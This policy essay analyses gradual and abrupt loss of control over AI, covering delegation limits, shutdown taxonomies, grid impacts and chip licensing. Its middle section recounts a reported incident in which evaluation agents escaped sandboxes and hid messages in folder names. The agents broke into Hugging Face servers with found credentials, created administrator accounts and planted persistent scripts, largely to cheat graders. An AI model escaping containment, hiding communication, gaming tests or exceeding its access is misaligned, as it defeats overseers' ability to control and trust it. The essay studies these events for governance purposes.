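Gradual loss of control offers no clear point at which to trigger an emergency shutdown. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks risks down into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For gradual loss, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that it displaces human labour, and the consequence is that humans lose autonomy. The hazard is also the product that AI companies are trying to build and their customers want to buy, so there is no malfunction for engineers to report and no obvious time for a government to intervene.

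The longer a society waits to reduce its dependence on AI, the more disruptive doing so becomes. Suppose a tax authority uses AI for 5% of its assessments. If the government switches the system off for a month, inspectors work overtime. Ten years later, the AI handles 95% of assessments, most of the inspectors have retired, and a month without it would stop the government from collecting much of its revenue. By then the dependence is far more dangerous, but a shutdown would also do far more damage. A minister who ordered one would cause immediate, visible harm to prevent something that many voters had not noticed. Christiano similarly argued that a society relying on fragile automation might need an explicit, large-scale effort to reduce its dependence, and that this effort might be very expensive.

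A halt to frontier AI workloads might also leave much of the delegated work unaffected, because that work could run on cheaper, older models that nobody considers dangerous.

A moratorium lasting decades, such as MIRI proposes, would remove much of the cause of gradual loss of control if it began early enough, because it would keep AI from becoming able to replace people in most jobs. But governments would have to impose it to prevent a slow process, before the harm was obvious.

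### From four kinds of remedy to three tools

Kulveit and his co-authors make four kinds of proposals. Governments and researchers could measure how much influence people are losing. They could limit the influence of AI, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, or taxing the revenue these systems generate. They could strengthen human influence through faster and more representative democratic processes and better forecasting. And they could try to work out how to align whole systems, so that economies and states keep serving people even when those institutions no longer need people.

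How to "align civilisation", in Duvenaud's phrase, is a research problem with no known solution. He thinks it is even more underfunded, relative to its importance, than ordinary work on loss of control, but says it is much harder to make progress on. Strengthening human influence is popular, since hardly anyone opposes better institutions, but he thinks it has to happen before people lose their power.

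*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) helps turn these broad aims into something an institution could do. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Controlling an AI system is not necessary for this, and it is not sufficient either, just as an excellent harvest is not enough to feed a farmer who cannot cook. Among other things, control requires a working loop in which somebody senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. People can lose control if any part of the loop fails, even if no AI gains it.

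This position's three practical tools correspond fairly closely to the parts of the loop. Continuous tracking provides the sensing. Precommitted thresholds settle part of the decision by fixing in advance the measurable levels at which a stated action must follow. Limits on delegation preserve people's ability to intervene by withholding some kinds of decision, permission or resource from AI systems.

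Tracking has to be continuous because no single event will prompt anyone to look. It also has to cover both how much effective influence people have at a given time and how likely they are to lose it permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki score the first from 0 (none) to 1 (a great deal) and give the second a separate value, which falls as permanent loss becomes more likely. Two ministries might each leave 80% of their casework to AI, and so have the same score for influence, although only one has kept enough trained caseworkers to take the work back. A tracker that counted only delegated decisions would miss this difference. Choosing indicators that give warning early enough is also hard, since Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators among the ways sensing can fail.

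One argument for limiting delegation to AI is that people lose the capacity to deliberate when they don't use it. For this reason, Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, proposes that humans keep certain high-impact decisions even if AI would make them better. He would also require a supermajority to change the budgets of institutions that work on long-term prevention, so that the money isn't diverted to passing crises. He describes this as deliberate inefficiency.

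However, this inefficiency harms people. If an AI system diagnoses cancer more accurately than doctors do, some patients will die because diagnosis is reserved for doctors. So it seems better to reserve for humans only the decisions that affect whether people can change course later, such as commanding soldiers, altering election rules or removing human officials' right to overrule a system. Hospitals and benefit offices could then delegate a great deal to AI, as long as they kept enough trained staff to take the work back.

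### Why fix the thresholds in advance

Delegation to AI happens in steps, and each step can look reasonable at the time, so it is hard to rely on watching the trend and stepping in when it becomes worrying. Suppose an agency gives AI another 2% of its decisions every quarter. After ten years, AI makes 80% of them, although no official ever approved more than 2% at a time. Each quarter, the savings are clear, but the loss of human capacity since the previous quarter is too small to notice.

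Officials need a threshold because they don't see the full harm of each step, including the difficulty of reversing it later. Most of that harm falls on people outside the agency, which keeps the savings while society loses some of its ability to manage without AI. The people judging the steps also change. After eight years, the agency has fewer staff who remember doing the work, its managers have built their careers on automation, and the advice it gets about further automation may come from an AI.

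*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* applies the same reasoning to governments and concludes that they should tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. A parliament has a reason to protect workers while it depends on their taxes and votes, but a later parliament might have no such reason, even if its members were equally well-meaning.

Sahoo describes a point beyond which recovery is no longer practical. Once human capacity in an institution falls below a critical level, rebuilding it means spending money to compete with AI systems that already do the job well, which no rational institution would choose to do. In his simulations, institutions reach this point within 15 to 20 years if governments do nothing, and within 25 to 35 years if they rely only on ways of contesting AI decisions and on guaranteed attention to important problems. These numbers come from assumptions in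 a short theoretical paper and are not forecasts. The more useful lesson is that timing matters, because procedures for challenging AI decisions need skilled people, and gradual erosion leaves fewer of them.

Thresholds set early will often be set badly. Someone choosing a number in 2027 cannot know how good AI will be in 2035 or which human skills will still matter. This is a reason to attach modest actions to them. On reaching 60%, for instance, the agency might have to stop delegating further until its staff had processed a month's cases unaided. If they managed it, the agency could continue, and if they failed, it would have learned something important while there was still time to retrain people. (A government that can set a threshold can usually also raise it, so a good threshold is useful only if the institution keeps to it.)

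### Resistance, conflict and reversal

The argument so far assumes that the public hardly reacts. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes this the centre of his criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He argues that Kasirzadeh's scenario and that of Kulveit and his co-authors include only feedback that makes things worse. Real societies, he says, also produce feedback that slows or reverses a trend, because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back.

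Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when rural workers attacked threshing machines. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI. AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier generations of displaced workers. Jedlička imagines "anti-AI radicals" opposing a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose incomes depend on the technology. He also expects the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy to lead to different outcomes from those in the United States.

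His own term, social singularity, refers to a break in social life that people cause because they expect transformative AI, possibly before such AI exists. If enough people believe that machines are about to replace them, their reaction could redirect or even stop the technology, and so help prevent the replacement they expected.

The charge that these scenarios contain no corrective feedback is a little unfair. In Kasirzadeh's account, society partly recovers from some shocks before it collapses, and Christiano had already described populist movements and countries that slow AI down. But Christiano dismissed both in a couple of sentences, and Jedlička is right that Kulveit and his co-authors deal with revolt only briefly, by supposing that AI-enhanced security forces would contain it. Corrective feedback deserves more attention than that, because it decides whether the whole scenario happens.

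Resistance has usually worked because employers and governments needed people. A writers' strike is effective if studios cannot make programmes without writers. Conscripts can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that locks up too many protesters loses their work and taxes. AI weakens all of these forms of pressure. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to protect jobs but to find that international competition makes this unworkable. He also thinks mass unemployment could make protest more dangerous for protesters. Most people now have jobs, so only a few can spend their days blocking roads. If 30% or 40% of the population could do so, the government might decide that it had to restrict the right to protest, and it would no longer need to let people move about freely so that they could work.

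Jedlička's own history lends some support to this reply. He acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect, that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that past success in escaping technological traps does not guarantee future success. Still, the reply assumes that competition forces nearly every country to take the same path. A large bloc that traded mainly within itself, or a group of countries that agreed on common limits, might be able to resist this pressure, and nobody has shown that they could not.

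So the criticism makes gradual disempowerment look less like the default, but still likely enough to take seriously. It also changes how people should guard against that outcome. If the public's power depends on its usefulness, that power is greatest now and may shrink, so unions, professional bodies and voters should try to turn it into lasting rules while employers and governments still need them. For example, a strike would have a more lasting effect if it won a legal limit on what management may delegate to AI than if it won a pay rise.

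Tracking could help direct this opposition. People notice redundancies and blame AI for them, sometimes wrongly, but hardly anyone notices when a ministry stops exercising its own judgement. Published figures on who makes which decisions would help people who feel vaguely uneasy to make specific demands. The figures should also record reversals. If hospitals or courts regularly take work back from AI systems without much trouble, that is evidence for Jedlička's view, and a tracker that counted only new delegations would make the shift to AI look steadier than it was. Differences between countries would be informative for the same reason.

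Taking resistance seriously also means preparing for it to turn violent. Jedlička thinks the future could follow the gradual scenario for years and then break into sudden unrest or revolution. Duvenaud thinks humanity will most likely go some way down the gradual path before an alignment failure or a much faster takeover interrupts it.

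## The case for one plan that covers both

Jedlička and Duvenaud both think a gradual process could end in a sudden break. If so, governments may not have to choose between preparing for abrupt loss of control and preparing for gradual loss. Several writers think the measures for each complement each other and belong in one plan. Emergency powers would deal with a sudden crisis, while tracking and limits on delegation would keep society able to use those powers.

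*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how analysts could detect loss of control from public information, describes it as "a matter of degree, not a threshold event". Chin and colleagues similarly argue that control exists at several levels, and that people can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. A hospital that cannot schedule operations without AI has lost some control, but the health ministry can still order it to train schedulers. On this view, a plan has to work at several levels at once, so it needs more than an off switch at the top.

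### Kasirzadeh's tiers and Apollo's permissions

For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends centralised control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. International monitors would watch the development of advanced AI, developers would follow strict protocols, and governments would coordinate their emergency response. She favours central control because dozens of agencies would not have time to confer if one system could disrupt everything at once.

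For accumulative risks, she wants a network of oversight bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risk building up across the banking system. A health regulator might notice that hospitals can no longer work without AI, and an electoral commission might notice a flood of fabricated video. Either problem might be tolerable alone, so the network would have to recognise when the combined damage was approaching a critical threshold.

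She combines the two in a framework with one tier for distributed monitoring and another for centralised oversight of advanced AI development. Much of the framework would use existing institutions. Her main argument is that separate groups now assess social harms, catastrophic risks and existential risks with separate methods, so dangers can build up unnoticed in the gaps between them.

This division of labour is sensible, but it is only a sketch. Kasirzadeh suggests setting the critical thresholds from risk assessments, past trends and expert opinion, and updating them regularly, but she leaves the values to later work. She considers the objection that nobody could track so many small disruptions, and replies that taking the complexity seriously would lead to better-targeted monitoring. That shows why tracking would be valuable, but not that it would work. She also doesn't explain what the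 central body would have to do when the network reported trouble.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, offers a combined plan that starts from individual deployments. It focuses on three things people can decide without knowing exactly how capable or well-behaved a model is: the deployment context (what the system does and where), the system's affordances (the tools and resources it can use) and its permissions (what it may do with them). An AI system that transcribes archived documents for an army is much less risky than one that helps select targets. A system with access to a social media site might be allowed to read posts but not publish them.

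Stix and colleagues propose restricting AI systems' permissions to the minimum each task needs and ruling out a few uses altogether, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. They expect commercial and strategic pressure to loosen these limits over the years, so they also want emergency plans that officials can easily put into effect. But they leave human disempowerment out of scope because it is so uncertain. Their plan covers the slow build-up to a loss of control through malfunction, but not a world in which every system works properly and people still lose their influence.

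### Gruetzemacher's taxonomy

In May 2026, Gruetzemacher gave more specific guidance on what to do after people lose control. His taxonomy first separates cases where recovery is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible, and he offers a response plan only for the former.

He then divides the costly cases by cause. In an adversarial loss, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. An accidental loss results from how systems and institutions interact. For instance, many AI agents might react to one another faster than any supervisor could follow, or a society might depend on AI for so long that it could no longer collectively decide to switch the AI off.

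An adversary adapts to whatever responders do, so Gruetzemacher prescribes escalating measures for adversarial losses of control. He borrows the escalation ladder from nuclear strategy, with more senior officials authorising each more drastic step. For accidental losses he prescribes circuit breakers, because he expects the trouble to stop once the systems are disconnected from each other. He models these on the automatic halts in US share trading when prices fall rapidly and the emergency shutdown systems in nuclear reactors. If someone tampers with a breaker, it should disconnect the system by default.

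Three severity classes then match the response to the incident, according to how much critical infrastructure the response would disrupt.

| Class | Disruption from the response | Escalatory measures (adversarial) | Circuit breakers (accidental) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, deploying other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sealed-off environments, points at which a person must approve |
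| 1 | Substantial parts of computing, networks or robotics | Network shutdowns, cutting off computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency limits on computing |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure on a very large scale | Shutting down electricity and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separating infrastructure across borders |

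A Class 0 incident might involve an agent that spreads malicious software from a data centre until its developer notices and shuts it down. In a Class 1 incident, authorities might switch off whole regions of a cloud computing service, and an outage lasting days could disrupt supply chains and cause severe shortages. Class 2 could mean switching off power grids, which would threaten medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would do this only if human disempowerment were imminent.

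Under his rule of proportion, a government should use a class of measures only when the incident is doing roughly as much damage as the measures would. He is therefore wary of Class 2 circuit breakers, which could be catastrophic if triggered by a false alarm. He allows an exception if the loss of control has already left people unable to carry out containment themselves. In every class, responders should remove the threat before they restore service, or the incident will recur.

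The taxonomy's main practical weakness is that somebody has to recognise which kind of incident is under way. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of scope, though he acknowledges that telling accidental from adversarial losses of control is very important. He also describes accidents in which deeply embedded systems coordinate in ways that resemble an attack. Mistaking an attack for an accident is the worse error, because officials may switch the attacker back on. The opposite mistake will probably keep systems off for longer than necessary. It therefore seems safer to assume an adversary when in doubt, at least in Class 0, where delay does little harm.

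### Would slow capture trip a circuit breaker?

Gruetzemacher sorts accidental losses by how fast and tightly connected the events are and by how deeply AI is embedded in infrastructure. Fast events with little embedding produce cascades similar to a stock market flash crash. Slow events with deep embedding produce what he calls slow capture, which is the same thing as gradual erosion. Because he classifies slow capture as an accidental loss, he prescribes a circuit breaker for it.

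This is probably the least convincing step in the taxonomy. By Gruetzemacher's own account, circuit breakers are meant for situations that move too fast or are too tightly connected. A trading halt responds to a steep fall within a day, so a market that lost half its value over ten years might never trigger one. Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a similar point about government in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. He warns that small gaps do not look like a problem until they accumulate, and that the result could be a gradual loss of visibility and control.

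Tripping a circuit breaker would not do much to repair dependence on AI either. A pause can end a loop of trading algorithms reacting to one another, but a ministry with no trained caseworkers left would still have none after a day without AI. It would also have a day's backlog, and it would depend on AI again once the breaker was reset.

The rule of proportion makes this worse. Slow capture may cause little visible damage for years, while switching the systems off would do more damage each year. An official who compared the two would conclude every year that it was too early to act.

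Some of Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers would still help. Caps on the rate of autonomous decisions and compulsory points of human approval could both slow delegation, but they are standing limits that don't trip or reset. He also has good reason to want something automatic, because a society that cannot bring itself to switch AI off needs a response that doesn't wait for it to decide. The trigger would have to be a precommitted threshold, such as one for the share of staff who can still do the work unaided, and the response would have to rebuild that capacity. Slow capture should probably have its own branch in the taxonomy, and Gruetzemacher concedes that his distinction between circuit breakers and escalatory measures is underdeveloped.

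Safety engineering offers a remedy better suited to slow capture. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, who studies industrial accidents. She found that control systems often degrade while nothing is going wrong, because organisations become complacent and operators' understanding falls out of date. Weaknesses build up until some event exposes several of them together. The recommended protection is regular audits, which can find problems that grow too slowly to trigger an alarm, and a review each time the system changes.

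### How each kind of loss feeds the other

The best argument for a single plan is that gradual loss of control makes an abrupt loss harder to stop. The same application of Leveson's work describes controllers who know they should take an AI system offline but are unwilling to. The company may need the revenue, an essential service may no longer run without the system, or powerful investors may object. The decision-makers may also have staked their reputations on the project, which makes it harder to admit it has gone wrong.

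Suppose that a halt would cost £1 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe costing £100 billion. A minister who compares expected costs should order the halt if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. If ten years of growing dependence raise the cost of the halt to £20 billion, the threshold rises to 20%. The minister would then need far stronger evidence to act, despite being just as brave and well informed as before. In a crisis like the one in *AI 2027*, where all the evidence is circumstantial, that higher threshold could easily determine whether the minister orders a halt.

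Erosion can also weaken the people who would give the order. They may depend on AI for information about what is happening and have fewer staff who can check it. A long period without accidents makes this more likely, because officials who have only been lucky may take it as proof that safeguards were unnecessary and relax them.

A crisis can in turn speed up delegation to AI. One of Gruetzemacher's mildest measures is to deploy AI against the misbehaving system. If that worked, its operators would have a strong reason to leave the defensive AI running with broad permissions, and few people would want to remove it soon after an attack. Kasirzadeh cites David Lyon's work on the COVID-19 pandemic, when emergency surveillance accelerated the adoption of AI-driven monitoring.

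A crisis could also reverse delegation to AI. Chatham House (2026), a British policy institute, thinks progress on global AI governance may be possible only when the harm from inaction becomes too great to ignore, which is close to MIRI's hope for a warning shot. A shutdown of several days would also show the public which hospitals and ministries could still function without AI.

Whether a crisis increases or reduces reliance on AI will probably depend on which responses are ready when it comes. A government will use more AI if that is the only response it has prepared, but rehearsed manual procedures would give it another choice. Leveson also warns that investigators tend to focus on the event that triggered an accident and neglect the organisational decay behind it. After an AI crisis, a government could make the same mistake by patching the model and remaining just as dependent on AI.

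These links are plausible, though most of the evidence for them comes from other industries and from reasoning about incentives. They give people who worry about abrupt loss a reason to care about dependence, even if they think gradual disempowerment will never happen by itself.

### Thin budgets and divided duties

One objection to a combined plan is that it spreads a government's money and skilled staff too thinly, leaving it with two weak programmes. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) give this some support in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They examined 19 studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They use this term to mean that supporting evidence exists but has significant limitations, not to estimate probability.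 They advise regulators with limited resources not to dismiss the risk, but also not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence.

The review covers models released up to mid-2025, before the incidents with OpenAI's agents. It excludes passive loss of control, so it gives no guidance on how much to spend on gradual erosion. Uuk and colleagues point out that tests for persuasion and autonomous replication are also useful against deliberate misuse, so some spending serves more than one purpose. But they consider monitoring after release insufficient for the most severe cases, in which people may be unable to detect the incident or recover from it. This counts against the cheapest combined plan, in which a government pays for monitoring and assumes that this covers both abrupt and gradual loss of control.

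Measures against abrupt and gradual loss of control can also conflict. Centralised control gives a few officials the power to switch off systems that millions use, and Kulveit and his co-authors worry about states that no longer need their citizens. If the central body used AI to inspect data centres and decide which alarms were real, it would be delegating more to AI, which the measures against gradual loss are meant to limit.

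Another objection is that when a plan covers everything, nobody is responsible for it. This can happen easily, as it did in Britain, although the cause there was a reorganisation rather than a combined plan. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department and split its responsibilities among three others. More than seven weeks later, MLex (2026) reported, it was still not settled which departments would handle some of its functions. The Cabinet Office had taken over AI strategy, while the business department kept AI growth, innovation and infrastructure. According to MLex, critics feared that legislation would stall, while supporters thought the new structure could eventually make technology policy more coherent.

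Under a single plan, Kasirzadeh's tiers could still be run by separate institutions with separate budgets, as long as each measure had a named owner and each tier had to respond to warnings from the other. A sector regulator that found dangerous dependence would then know which official to tell, and that official would have to act or explain publicly why not.

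## Can AI companies stop their own frontier systems quickly?

The strategy for abrupt loss of control assumes that somebody can switch off a dangerous AI system. This is easiest when the system still runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, and the developer wants it to stop. A company that struggles with this case is unlikely to manage harder ones, such as stopping copies outside its control. Someone also needs the legal power to order a shutdown.

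The evidence suggests that a company can end a job quickly once it knows which one. Finding out that something is wrong takes far longer, and tracking down every running copy of a model can take days. Most of this evidence comes from the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026.

### How OpenAI's agents got out

OpenAI measures its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must find a software weakness and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents work in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. For these tests OpenAI switches off some safeguards so that the results reflect what the model can do. The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach Artifactory, a service inside OpenAI's network that downloads and stores software packages.

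OpenAI's technical report describes how agents got out through Artifactory. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another there, at first to ask for missing files. By 26 May they had found a way to make Artifactory fetch things from the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this at about the same time, but the leaders responsible for incident response still had not grasped its significance in early July. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

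A week later the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let a program into a system), rebuilt the service and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. They soon rebuilt the message board, this time hiding messages in folder names.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The agents suspected that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tests. Over the next three days they ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded private code. They went from a single server process to administrative control across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

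Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably the intruders. It made the connection because of a separate alert on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were mostly trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the right answer but kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. The intrusion therefore did not improve their scores.

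OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. The incident was therefore a fairly easy test of whether a company can stop its own systems, since a model that tried to keep running would presumably be harder to stop. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

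### Jobs, credentials and networks

A developer or its suppliers can stop a workload (the training or running of a model) in five main ways. The speeds below are rough estimates for staff who have prepared.

| Method | Who controls it | How fast it acts | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the job | The developer | Minutes, once staff know which job | Little, apart from unsaved work |
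| Revoking credentials | The developer, and each outside service that issued them | Minutes for each credential | Every other job that shares the credential |
| Isolating the network | The developer and its cloud provider | Minutes to hours | Research that needs the internet, and any customer service on the same network |
| Cutting power | The data-centre operator | Minutes, with staff on site | Everything in the building |
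| Withholding a chip licence | Whoever issues the licences | Up to the remaining life of the licence | Everything on the licensed chips |

Ending the job is the most precise method. OpenAI's responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs on the evening of 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. But ending a job does not undo changes it has already made. On Hugging Face's servers, the agents had installed a script that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. Stopping the agent that wrote the script would not have stopped the script, and any other agent that knew about it could have used it. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access.

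Companies can also easily miss a copy. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all workloads involving the family of research models behind the intrusion. On 29 July they found another checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, which had been running with little traffic. OpenAI is now developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task, which suggests that its responders had no quick way to do this in July. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal to make developers of the most powerful models keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down those models.

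Revoking credentials is useful when staff can't find every job, because an agent without working keys can do much less damage. OpenAI tried it on 5 July. The rebuilt Artifactory came online early the next morning. About 47 hours later, agents were using it to reach the internet through weaknesses that did not depend on the old credentials. After they stole Artifactory's signing key on 13 July, they could issue themselves new administrator credentials. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

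AI agents can obtain credentials that only another company can cancel. OpenAI could not cancel the Hugging Face keys its agents had collected, so it had to ask Hugging Face to do it. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Responders also could not revoke an Artifactory login for the misbehaving agents alone, because many of OpenAI's research jobs used the same login.

Software companies have begun to sell this method. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes the "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which lets an operator block the credentials of a single request, session or agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account. Salesforce says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for credentials the product manages, but OpenAI's agents did much of their damage with keys they had found in public or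 forged.

Network isolation stops an agent from reaching the outside world but leaves it running, so investigators have a chance to study it. The sandboxes already had a form of isolation, but the agents got round it through a service that OpenAI had deliberately left reachable. On 20 July OpenAI denied all outbound connections from these workloads for a time and cut them off from Artifactory.

A compromised job may also be able to change the controls that isolate it. On 19 July agents set up public entry points in OpenAI's cloud account that could have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI's new design therefore has two separate sets of network controls, one around each sandbox and another around the whole cluster, and is meant to prevent workloads from changing either. Even perfect isolation would not help if the computation itself were the concern, as with a training run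 that was making a dangerous model more capable.

### A few owners and many customers

The lower layers mostly belong to other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. But Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are part of companies with huge fleets of chips. If OpenAI's own staff could not stop a model, for instance because agents had taken over their administrator accounts, they would have to ask the companies that rent them the hardware to stop it.

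An AI company that wanted to shut down its systems would have few hardware owners to contact. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The sites are also few enough to count. Epoch AI's database covers 99 AI data centres, with 15 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing power as about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in total at the end of 2025, so one site today has nearly as much computing power as a leading developer was using a year ago.

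A fast halt may be harder than this concentration makes it look. A few dozen phone calls would reach the operators of most of the largest sites, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in September 2026 that the 86 sites it then covered held 44% of global AI computing power. Some of the rest is in smaller sites that could run a finished model even if they were too small to train one.

Shutting down a whole site could also stop unrelated work, because Epoch AI finds that a lot of AI computing power is not used by the top frontier laboratories. A provider that switched off a building to stop one tenant's model could cut off many other customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its own computing power roughly evenly between research and serving about a billion users. Stopping an experiment affects some researchers, but stopping the model behind a popular product affects hospitals, schools and software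 companies within minutes. OpenAI's customers noticed nothing in July because the models in the incident were running in research.

### What happens if the power goes off

Software can't run without electricity, but data centres are designed to keep running when the grid fails, so cutting the grid supply may not stop an AI system quickly. *Incident Review*, a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's power grids, describes an incident near a cluster of data centres in Virginia on 10 July 2024.

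A component failed on a transmission line at about 7 p.m. The line's automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect it, which caused six brief dips in voltage in 82 seconds. Many data centres have systems that count such dips and, after about three in a minute, move the whole site onto backup power until someone manually switches it back. The grid lost around 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand. Most of it dropped off at the third dip and did not return for hours.

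If a utility disconnected a data centre to stop an AI system, the system would probably keep running, because batteries or flywheels take over instantly and supply power until diesel generators start. The site's operator would have to shut down the backup supply too, which requires cooperative staff or physical access.

The Virginia event also gives an idea of how a sudden halt would affect other customers' electricity. When a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, generators briefly produce more than people use, so the grid's frequency rises. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. In July 2024, the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and settled after about four minutes. Voltage reached 7% above its nominal level, and operators had to bring it down. Neither rose enough to endanger the grid.

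On 22 July 2026, a failure on another Virginia line caused a much larger drop in data centre demand, of nearly 4,000 MW. PJM, which runs the grid in that part of the United States, had never seen a larger event of this kind. Data centres first moved about 3,000 MW of demand onto backup generators. This raised the voltage so much that a second group, using about 1,100 MW, disconnected. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the peak frequency as 60.092 hertz. PJM turned down power stations and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, well within the 30 minutes that the rules allow.

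So a grid can survive the sudden loss of almost 4% of its demand, at least on an ordinary summer morning. Colossus 2 has 1,246 MW of computing equipment, and Epoch AI adds 20–50% for cooling and other overheads, which makes roughly 1,500–1,900 MW at full capacity. Stopping it at once should affect the grid much as the July 2024 event did. The 99 tracked sites have a total capacity of 20.4 GW and typically use 60–80% of it, so stopping them all together might remove 12–16 GW of demand, three to four times as much as in July 2026. The sites are on several separate grids, which would help, but the second wave of disconnections in Virginia shows that one sudden loss can trigger another.

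The main danger comes from shutting down without warning. A grid operator that has warning can turn power stations down as demand falls, so a company could avoid most of the risk by telling the operator first and then shutting sites down in stages over perhaps half an hour. It would need to do this even if it only ended the jobs and left the power on, because idle chips use much less electricity than busy ones. NERC also recommends agreeing on how fast large customers may reconnect, since bringing thousands of megawatts back at once would cause a sudden jump in demand. In an extreme emergency, officials might reasonably skip the staging and accept some risk to the grid.

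Grid operators are still adapting to large data centres. NERC (2026) reports that, since 2022, data centres and similar customers have repeatedly disconnected in ways that planning studies did not predict. In May 2026 it issued its most serious kind of alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), telling grid companies to address the risk. Regulators then ordered it to submit the first binding standards by the end of December. Those standards will not specify which disturbances a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting. PJM expects that requirement in 2027. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest single AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues, the loss of one site could be as large as the whole July 2026 event within about a year.

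### Chips that need permission to run

All the methods described so far depend on people at the developer, the cloud provider or the data centre doing what they are asked. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid operating licence. The licensing authority could stop a workload by refusing to renew the licence, and nobody at the site could override that decision.

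How fast this works depends on how long each licence lasts. With 30-day licences, an emergency on a random day would leave the chips running for another 15 days on average. Hourly licences would cut the average to 30 minutes, but then any fault in the licensing system that lasted more than an hour could stop every chip that relied on it, including those in hospitals. An authority could add an immediate "stop" signal to longer licences, but someone who controlled the site's network could block that signal much more easily than they could get round a licence's expiry.

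Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to circumvent them. The proposal also requires countries with access to cutting-edge chips to agree that all such chips will have the mechanism. An agreement would not affect the millions of chips already in data centres unless somebody could retrofit them. So licensing could become a good backstop in the 2030s, when most of today's chips will be obsolete, but it offers little help in the next few years.

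### What MIRI said a halt would need

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by MIRI researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), includes these methods in a much longer list. Because the paper considers a worldwide halt, the list also includes measures that a company would not need to stop its own model, such as inspecting chip factories and tracking key researchers. The paper grades each measure by technological readiness. "High" means that no technological hurdles remain, "medium" that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" that no working prototype exists.

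Several of the most relevant measures already had a high grade in July 2025, including tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and restricting what happens inside them, for example with kill switches for chips. Protecting model weights from theft had a medium grade. Controlling chips through hardware features had a low grade, as did monitoring workloads through software, which the researchers thought might be easier to subvert. They noted that most plans for a halt rely on some measures with a low grade.

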